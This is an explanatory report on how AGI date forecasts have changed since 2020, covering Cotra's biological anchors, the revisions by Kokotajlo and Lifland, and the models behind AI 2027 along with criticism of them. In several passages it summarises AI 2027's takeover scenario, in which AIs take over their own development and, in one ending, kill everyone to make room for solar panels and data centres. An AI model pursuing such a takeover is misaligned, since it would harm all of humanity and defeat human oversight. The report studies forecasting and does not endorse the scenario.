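# Predicted dates for AGI since 2020: AI-risk forecasters, frontier lab leaders and effective accelerationists

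## What is an AGI date, and whose dates are compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they are trying to build it, or something close to it. There is no agreed test for AGI, but people still predict when it will arrive. They have done so far more often since 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that convinced many researchers that scale alone would greatly advance AI.

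The people who give these dates disagree about whether AGI would be good, but many of them seem to agree that it is near. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and humanity may lose control of it. Both may have read the same evidence well, but they may also have been dating different events or influencing each other. The record since 2020 is now long enough to check, because some of the predicted dates have passed and several forecasters have changed theirs many times.

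### Three camps and the people who straddle them

AI-risk forecasters think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they publish estimates of when it will arrive. The main ones in this report are Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, and Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Their forecasts are the best documented. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's estimates back to 2018 and Lifland's to 2020.

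Lab leaders run the companies that train the most capable models: Sam Altman at OpenAI, Amodei at Anthropic and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want the fastest possible technological progress. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, co-founded the movement and is its best-known voice.

Membership in each group depends on what people do and argue for, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 and fears it still belongs with the AI-risk forecasters.

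Amodei is hard to classify because he runs a lab and also warns about what labs are building. In 2026 he called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown of frontier development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump rejected it. Amodei still counts as a lab leader because his position gives him access to unreleased models and some power over whether his own dates come true, both of which forecasters outside the labs lack. OpenAI likewise has some power over its stated aim of an AI researcher by March 2028, which is partly a forecast and partly a plan.

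Musk is harder to place because he has warned about AI for years, runs a lab, and champions acceleration. His job puts him with the lab leaders, but his dates should not be treated as typical of any camp.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in 2024 over doubts about how the company would handle AGI. His median date for AGI moved from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined. He counts as a risk forecaster because he made nearly all of his detailed forecasts, including AI 2027, after he left or as part of arguments about the danger of AGI.

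People and opinions move between the camps, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. In 2021 Lifland gave a late date for AGI partly because he assumed that people who expected it soon were more likely to go into AI and AI safety. By mid-2024 his median had moved from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. The AI Futures Project's forecasters say in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they give a little weight to lab researchers who keep predicting that AI research will soon be automated.

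### Median, mode and the chance by a given year

A forecaster who has thought about AGI carefully holds a spread of probabilities over many years. Take an invented forecaster who writes this down at the start of 2026:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 18% | 43% |
| 2029 | 10% | 53% |
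| 2030 | 7% | 60% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The modal year is the single most likely one, here 2027. The 25% for 2031–2040 is larger, but it averages only 2.5% a year. The median date is when the probability that AGI has arrived reaches 50%, here during 2029. The mode is earlier than the median because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. AGI could arrive decades after the modal year, but no more than a few years before it.

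One person can truthfully say "2027 is the most likely year", "my median is 2029" and "there is a 40% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2030". Someone who hears only the first statement will think she is far more confident than she is, because by her own numbers there is a three-in-four chance that 2027 ends without AGI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that his median had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggested thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team wrote down what it thought most likely, and that one could debate whether that meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

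When the AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post overstated the change in its forecast. As the project complained, they compared the old mode, 2027, with the new model's central output. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a substantial delay, but counting from 2027 adds a year to it.

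The project also distinguishes its model's forecasts from its members' own, which adjust for the model's faults. In January 2026, Lifland's median for full coding automation was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier. Where both figures exist, the adjusted one is the person's forecast.

### What the dates are dates of

"AGI" covers several milestones, and a gap of some years between two forecasters may be nothing more than a gap between two definitions.

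| Milestone | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | A similar but somewhat stronger coding milestone, used in the forecasts published with AI 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI |
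| AGI, in the general sense | AI does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people |
| TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Powerful AI | Roughly, AI is above Nobel-laureate level in most fields and can act autonomously |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
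| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Some of these milestones build on others. A superintelligence is by definition a TED-AI, and a TED-AI would count as AGI in the general sense and could do the research and coding that the narrower milestones require. AC, SC and SAR come in roughly that order, because research includes coding and also requires judging which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland use "AGI" to mean TED-AI, so their AGI dates are for a stricter milestone than the word suggests.

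Other pairs have no fixed order. Most forecasters expect a company to automate its programmers well before AI can do most office work, but the definitions don't require this. Powerful AI, Amodei's preferred term, is close to TED-AI. It sets a very high bar in most fields and is less specific about the rest. HLMI is broader than TED-AI because "every task" includes physical work and the machines must also be cheaper than people. A superintelligence could exist for years before there were enough robots to meet that standard.

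Forecasters disagree about how far apart the milestones are. In April 2025 Lifland put only one year between his median for SC and his median for AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI, so the later milestones should follow quickly. People who doubt this feedback loop will put SC and AGI further apart, even if they agree on the date for SC. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, every author expects SAR to arrive in 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

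Forecasters can also disagree about what today's evidence shows about the milestone, so the same rise in benchmark scores can change one forecaster's date but not another's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it also notes that Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, give different dates in large part because Mechanize trusts benchmarks less than Lifland does as a guide to how close HLMI is.

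Some dates refer to events rather than capabilities. Zvi lists several, among them the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the moment when AI is visibly in charge. Kokotajlo's forecasts include both kinds. He estimated a date for human–machine parity in 2018 and for HLMI in early 2020. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030, and in 2023 he gave a median for when 99% of fully remote jobs could be automated. The AI Futures Project joins all of these into one line for "AGI". That is defensible because he seems to have had much the same thing in mind throughout, but small movements early in the line mean very little.

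Musk's dates have the same problem. According to *Маск*, a Russian news report on sia.ru, he expected AGI by 2029, then said in April 2024 that AI might be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025 and smarter than all humans combined within five years. An AI smarter than any individual would be AGI under most definitions, so either he had moved his AGI date about four years earlier or he meant something weaker by "smarter".

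### Drift

Drift is how many years a stated date moves for each year that passes. A forecaster who always says AGI is five years away would say 2025 in 2020 and 2031 in 2026. His date has moved six years in six years, a drift of +1. If he had said 2029 every time, his drift would be 0. A forecaster who goes from 2050 to 2040 over two years has a drift of −5.

A steady +1, meaning a median date that moves one year later every year, does not prove bad faith or bad method. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) states the usual principle that good Bayesians should not be able to predict which way they will update. If you know that you will say "later" next year, you should say it now. But this principle holds for probabilities, not for medians. Suppose that someone thinks each year has a 13% chance of bringing AGI, given that it hasn't come yet. Her median will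 always be about five years away, without any contradiction. Six years without AGI would be unremarkable on her view (a 43% chance), though fifteen would be awkward (about 12%).

The invented forecaster in the table shows the same effect. If 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, she strikes out the first two rows and scales up the rest. Her median moves from the autumn of 2029 to the end of 2031, a drift slightly above +1, and her chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 60% to 47%. She could not have predicted that fall, because the probability had a 25% chance of rising to 100% instead, and the two possibilities average 60%.

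Time passing without AGI can only push a forecaster's median date later. A median that moves earlier means the forecaster has learned something or reconsidered, so negative drift is more informative than positive drift.

Over short periods, drift is mostly noise. In August 2025 Kokotajlo gave a median around the end of 2029, and in November he said "around 2030". The AI Futures Project plots a year given without a month at its midpoint, so its graph shows a move of half a year in three months, a drift of +2, though he may hardly have changed his mind.

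### Turning phrases into years

Few people state a median. FutureSearch remarks that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. Its chart manages to put fifteen entries under one definition, "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". Amodei and Hassabis are among them, though FutureSearch admits that for some forecasters the definition is a stretch. Altman, Musk and Verdon are absent. Their dates, and many others, exist only as phrases, which need a fixed reading if they are to be compared at all:

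| Phrase | Reading |
| --- | --- |
| "2030" | The middle of 2030 |
| "By 2030" | Any time up to the end of 2030 |
| "Within five years" | Any time up to five years after the statement |
| "A few years" | Two to five years after the statement |
| "Probably by 2030" | A median no later than the end of 2030 |
| "Could", "as early as 2026" | An earliest date, with no median |
| "30% by 2040" | One point on a curve, with no median |

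The ranges can be very wide. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" means two to five, that is anywhere from March 2030 to June 2038. Giving the date as 2032, by assuming 3,000 days, would add precision that his statement doesn't have.

Predictions worded with "could" or "as early as" lose the most meaning when they are shortened to a date. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but added that it might take much longer. Without that caveat, his statement reads as a prediction for 2026. Extrapolations can also be mistaken for predictions. In the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a naive extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This projection is conditional, so it would be wrong to record it as her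 median.

Converting a single probability into a median date requires a guess about the rest of the distribution. In 2018, Kokotajlo put 30% on human–machine parity by 2040, which the AI Futures Project converted to a median of "something like 2070". A constant yearly chance would imply about 2061. In early 2020 he put 40% on parity by 2040, which the project converted to 2050, compared with 2047 under a constant chance. Neither conversion is wrong, but the two medians for 2018 differ by most of a decade because they spread the remaining 70% differently over the years after 2040.

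None of these readings corrects for a speaker's habits. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests that when the heads of AI companies said "six months", six to 18 months was a good reading. That is a judgement about accuracy, and including it in the conversion would hide the errors that a comparison is meant to find.

Forecasts are also easily quoted without their conditions. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in 2027 and said in the same sentence that they were assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They were also urging the industry to pause, and if the labs did pause and 2027 passed without a SAR, the forecast would not have been wrong.

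## How did AI-risk forecasters' dates move from 2020 to early 2025?

Most AI-risk forecasters with recorded predictions between 2020 and early 2025 moved their dates earlier, some by decades. Many started from a report that Ajeya Cotra posted in September 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where many of these forecasters write. Cotra was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the report widely because its conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view".

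Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that a transformative system could be somewhat less capable than a person overall, as long as it automated enough work. TAI is therefore a slightly lower bar than AGI, so a forecast date for TAI should be a little earlier than one for AGI.

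### From a brain to a date

Cotra's method has four steps. The first is to estimate how much computation the human brain does. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. That gives roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague who studied the question separately, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Neurons might also do computation inside the cell, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this would change the total much only if each neuron did over a thousand times as much internal computation as a synapse does.

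The second step is to choose the size of the AI. Cotra started with the size of the brain and multiplied it by 100, because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts (a camera is far less efficient than an eye, for example). She then divided by ten because a transformative model wouldn't need all of a brain's abilities, which left a model ten times the size of the brain.

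The third step, estimating the computation needed to train such a model, is by far the least certain. Cotra used six comparisons, called "biological anchors", and gave each a weight. The table takes its medians from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) and its weights from Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors* (2022).

| Anchor | What training a transformative model takes | Median FLOP | Weight |
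| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | As much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback after a second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
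| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | n/a | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the short and long horizons the opposite weights, 15% and 20%. The three neural-network anchors total 65% either way.

"Horizon" here means how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked at once, but it may take ten years to tell whether someone who starts a company did well. For the neural-network anchors, training takes roughly H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the horizon in seconds, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much compute. The middle of the short range is about 32 seconds, which gives 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, close to the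 figure in the table. Cotra told Filan that H mattered more than anything else except the estimate of the brain itself.

The lifetime anchor starts much lower. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only around ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised the figure and gave it little weight because machines had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also reasoned that if a transformative model cost a million dollars, someone would already have built one.

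Cotra's last step was to estimate when someone could afford the necessary computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

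A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a training run requiring 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion. If falling compute prices and better algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, the run would cost about $150 billion by 2040, after eight halvings from each. Spending on the largest run would have reached about $180 billion by then, so a 10³³ FLOP run would become affordable around 2040. Cotra did this calculation for every anchor, with a wide spread around each, and took a weighted average of the results.

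Cotra estimated a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, and rounded the median to 2050. Her more conservative assumptions gave a median of 2090 and her more aggressive ones 2040, according to the table in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. The chance of TAI by 2036 ranged from 2% under the conservative assumptions to 45% under the aggressive ones. Open Philanthropy most needed this estimate for 2036, since it wanted to know whether TAI within 10 to 20 years was likely enough to plan for. Cotra found that giving all the anchors equal weight hardly changed the median but greatly changed the chances for the next five or ten years. In 2021 she summed up her own view as "uncertain between 10 years and 80 years".

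### What Karnofsky and Yudkowsky made of it

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, used the report to make his own forecast in 2021. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* put at least a 10% chance on TAI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. Karnofsky conceded most of the criticisms. He did not expect anyone to build TAI through one gigantic run of trial and error, and he thought that a lack of data, training environments or research ideas might hold AI back even when computation was plentiful. But on Cotra's projections, by 2060 companies could afford almost any training run that anyone had thought necessary, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by then.

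He normally uses that phrase for a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because he thought that such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof. Without that adjustment, his median would have been earlier than 2060. In 2021, he also said that he could sympathise with probabilities of TAI ranging from 25% to 75% by 2060, and from 10% to 50% by 2036.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for much longer than either of them, thought the exercise was worthless and titled his reply "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". People had been comparing computers with brains for decades, and in the 1990s this had produced dates between 2010 and 2030. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always seem to put AI about 30 years away, as a 2020 forecast of 2050 did. Astral Codex Ten paraphrased him as saying that,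 two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

Open Philanthropy answered the charge of a sliding date with Cotra's attempt to show that her method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to about 2050. This is a good answer to Platt's pattern, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's deeper objection that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how people will actually build AI. He expected researchers to find a new paradigm that nobody could express as a steady gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the existing paradigm was going to take until the 2050s, he reasoned, they would have decades to look for another, so AGI would come sooner than Cotra said.

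Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would come earlier than 2050 but almost never named a year. Alexander found one exception, the even odds on 2030 that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan, and noted that Yudkowsky hadn't been entirely serious. His reluctance fits his argument that no available method could reveal the timelines, though he said he would love to know them too. His forecast can be checked, but it is hard to score because it would be equally right if AGI came in 2027 or in 2045.

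### Cotra's revision and the number that was wrong

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI (TAI) from 2050 to 2040. She also raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and put 60% on TAI by 2050. She noted that a forecaster should go from 15% to 35% on seeing evidence that is three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

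But her most important reason was that she had changed the milestone she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon produce AI that could do the rest. In her rough example, a field that needs ten years of work to build an AI scientist would need only one if it first built AI developers that sped up the work tenfold. She credited this point to discussions with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and others. Some of the ten-year shift in her forecast therefore reflects a lower bar rather than evidence that AI was progressing faster.

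The lower bar also shortened the horizon. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills as quickly as people do, which would probably take long and expensive training. An AI that mainly writes code and runs experiments might not need to learn that quickly. She added a new anchor for a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. She also corrected an error in her 2020 computing prices, since a dollar had bought nearly ten times more computation than she had assumed. Finally, she accounted for AI profits being reinvested in hardware and research, which she had left out of her fixed trends.

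Developments in the world came lower on her list. Deep learning had not stalled, and scores on some benchmarks had risen notably faster than forecasters predicted. Other developments pointed to later dates. Companies had done less with language models than she expected, and the Chinchilla result of 2022 had shown that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size, faster than her report assumed. Readers disputed that Chinchilla pointed to later dates, because a more efficient training method should bring AI closer. Both views are coherent. Needing more data makes a brain-sized model more expensive to train, but a more efficient method reaches a given level of performance sooner.

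In 2026 Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to see why its median now looked about 20 years too late. He drew on an analysis by John Crox, who had compared Cotra's forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Overall, the effective computation behind the largest models grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold she had projected.

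Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵, the increase she was measuring, takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than twelve at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Christiano read an older study of six fields as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then assumed a slower rate still, because she considered a transformative model a harder and vaguer target than image recognition. Later research instead found faster progress on hard tasks, because more improvements remain to be found.

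Cotra's critics of 2020–2022 were right to differing degrees. Alexander judges that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not arrived, though Yudkowsky was right that AGI would probably come before 2050. A blogger called Nostalgebraist had argued that the model depended mainly on an assumption that computer chips would keep improving. He picked the wrong variable, but he was right that one or two guesses determined the result, and he noted in passing how thin the evidence on algorithms was. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. Ranges would have given early dates more probability. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast made in 2026.

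A reader suggested in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that social pressure may have set Cotra's answer, and that if she had got algorithms right she would have adjusted something else until she reached a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had little choice because she had used the only usable study, and that even the study's own rate would have given too late a date. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision changed about five assumptions, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She evidently had other ways to reach an earlier date in 2020, and she used them after the people around her had become more worried. This weakens Alexander's reply, but it doesn't show that pressure caused the change, which Cotra made before ChatGPT's release changed the wider mood.

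Astral Codex Ten presumed in 2026 that Cotra's dates had moved earlier again since 2022, but it gave no new median. Her conditional extrapolation from that year doesn't give one either.

By 2024 effective computation had become the basis of arguments for much earlier dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* is the best known, and Alexander still recommended it in 2026 as an especially well-written version. In Alexander's own outline of the argument, AI is on track to gain 1,000 to 10,000 times more effective computation by the end of the decade. It should then improve by about as much as it had in the previous three years, which would intuitively make it smarter than people. This argument doesn't depend on comparisons with the brain or the genome, but it does rely on a judgement that one more improvement of that size is enough, which plays much the same role as Cotra's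 anchors.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland converge

The AI Futures Project's two forecasters started this period far apart. Here are their medians as AI Futures Project records them, with the milestone where it was not simply AGI:

| When stated | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 (human–machine parity, inferred) | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 (HLMI, inferred) | |
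| November 2020 | 2030 (point of no return) | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (TAI) |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

Kokotajlo's big shift came in 2020, and part of it may reflect a change of milestone from HLMI to the point of no return, which could come well before HLMI. But by August 2021 he was giving about 2029 for AGI itself, so most of the shift seems to have been a real change of mind. The project's record doesn't include a reason for it. GPT-3 came out between the two 2020 statements.

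His median then moved from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI and stayed at 2027 until January 2025, through two years in which AI changed a great deal. He wrote that things had gone mostly as he expected, so the fast progress gave him no reason to bring his date forward. He was also planning around that date. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50%.

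In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date a year later, to 2028. He credited an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing, known as "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with an estimate of when AI will reach the top of a benchmark of research-engineering tasks, then adds the time needed to close each gap between doing well on the benchmark and doing the real job. He suspected that he was receptive to the argument because of the apparent slowdown in companies' gains from ever-larger pretraining runs (the first and biggest stage of training a language model).

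Lifland's date moved 29 years earlier in about four years, a drift of roughly −7. He described his 2021 view as roughly Karnofsky's, including the 50% chance of TAI by 2060, and Karnofsky had based his numbers largely on Cotra's report. Three of the best-known dates in the field at the time therefore relied on much the same estimate of the brain's computing power and the same slow rate of algorithmic progress.

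Benchmark results accounted for the first ten years of Lifland's 29-year shift. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects. His median for TAI became 2050, with about a 20% chance by 2036. This was clean evidence because the forecasters had recorded their predictions before the results came out.

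Lifland's date then fell a further twelve years, from 2050 to 2038 in January 2024, though he says he has forgotten exactly why. He thinks it was probably because progress was faster than he expected, with GPT-4 as an example, and perhaps because he had more fully absorbed Cotra's revision. Kokotajlo's median did not change when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but Lifland was starting from 2050, so the model could surprise him much more. At some point he also switched his milestone from TAI to the stricter TED-AI, so his move was, if anything, larger than the dates suggest.

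In December 2024 Lifland moved his date from 2035 to 2032 because draft versions of the team's timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected, and because AI had done better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a research-engineering benchmark. By April 2025 two versions of the model had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own estimate was 2030, since he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete and other forecasting methods gave later dates. He added a year to get from superhuman coder to AGI, which put his AGI date at 2031. The modelling work that made his date earlier that winter had made Kokotajlo's later, and the gap between them had shrunk from 31 years in 2021 to three.

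### The company they kept

Of the 29 years that Lifland's date moved, he attributes only the remaining three, from mid-2024, at least partly to the people around him. Their influence was probably larger than that. He took his first date from Karnofsky, Cotra's revision probably influenced his second big move, and he then worked with Kokotajlo on the scenario that became AI 2027.

Cotra wrote in 2022 that most of her social group had a gut-level belief in short timelines, and that it helped many of them, including her, justify careers spent on AI risk. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, though she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called them too early. She admitted she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been. She also saw an opposite bias, toward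 revising too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier forecast look foolish.

Forecasters can have good reasons to be swayed by their friends. Friends who follow AI closely pass on arguments and results, and Shulman and Christiano made a substantive point about automating AI research. Some of the evidence also came from outside the group, including scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and measurements of progress in algorithms. That progress turned out to be far faster than Cotra had estimated, so her worried friends were right to call her dates too late.

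It is much harder to tell whether the group then moved its dates too early. Lifland, for example, discounted short timelines in 2021 because of a selection effect that was still present in 2024, when the same kind of people helped to bring his date forward. He had reason to trust them more, since progress had surprised him repeatedly and always in their direction. But those surprises were about how fast AI was improving, and none of them settled how much further it had to go.

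## Why did the AI 2027 authors move their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026?

AI 2027, published on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which the AI agents of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automate coding early in 2027 and then AI research, giving the company superintelligence by the end of the year. In the worse of its two endings, the AIs kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

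*AI 2027* took its year from Kokotajlo, whose median date for AGI was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024. He based that date on what companies could gain by training AI to act as an agent, and on a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, before the team had formal models. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but one of the authors wrote in the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that it was too late to rewrite the whole story to happen a year later. In a footnote on the first page, the authors wrote that their medians were somewhat later than the scenario, which showed "something like our mode".

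### Two models of a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents two models of when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. Under its definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The first forecasting model extends a trend that METR had just measured in AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% success, the best public model of March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes, and the forecasters estimated that horizons were doubling every four and a half months. They disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, with Jurkovic's middle estimate at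 a month and a half of work and Lifland's at ten years.

Ten working years is about 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, which takes just over 16 doublings. At a steady four and a half months per doubling, that takes six years, until 2031. Jurkovic's month and a half takes ten doublings, until the end of 2028. But Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that trend, 16 doublings take only about 37 months, until spring 2028, and ten take 29 months, until August 2027.

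The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than their public ones. Finally, it shortens the total time to account for AI speeding up research along the way. This last adjustment had a large effect, because Lifland's median was 2027 but neither of his trends reaches a superhuman coder before 2028 without it.

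The second model uses the benchmarks-and-gaps argument to estimate how long each gap will take to close after AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench. Lifland's middle estimates were 18 months for handling month-long tasks, three for large codebases and six for working without ready-made feedback. With the other gaps, his total was about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch forecasters' estimates for the same gaps added up to about 75 months.

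| Superhuman coder, median and 80% range (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | n/a |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

All three overall forecasts were later than the scenario, and the outside forecasters' was six years later.

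### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a post called "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". It mainly criticized the superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. A reader who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder.

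titotal also showed how little the data constrained the answer. METR had only 11 data points. Two curves with three parameters each fitted them about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six plausible stories about the same data gave superhuman coders anywhere from 2026 to never.

Other complaints were about presentation. In their write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but their simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. Members of the team also shared a graph online as AI 2027's prediction, but it came from neither model, and Lifland agreed that it didn't represent either one.

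The most consequential finding was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The cause was a bug in the code, which interpolated the total speed of research instead of the extra speed that AI provides. If AI speeds up research 1.1-fold today and will do so 8.5-fold once there is a superhuman coder, the speed-up halfway there should be 1.87-fold. The code gave 3.06-fold, so research in the model accelerated much too soon.

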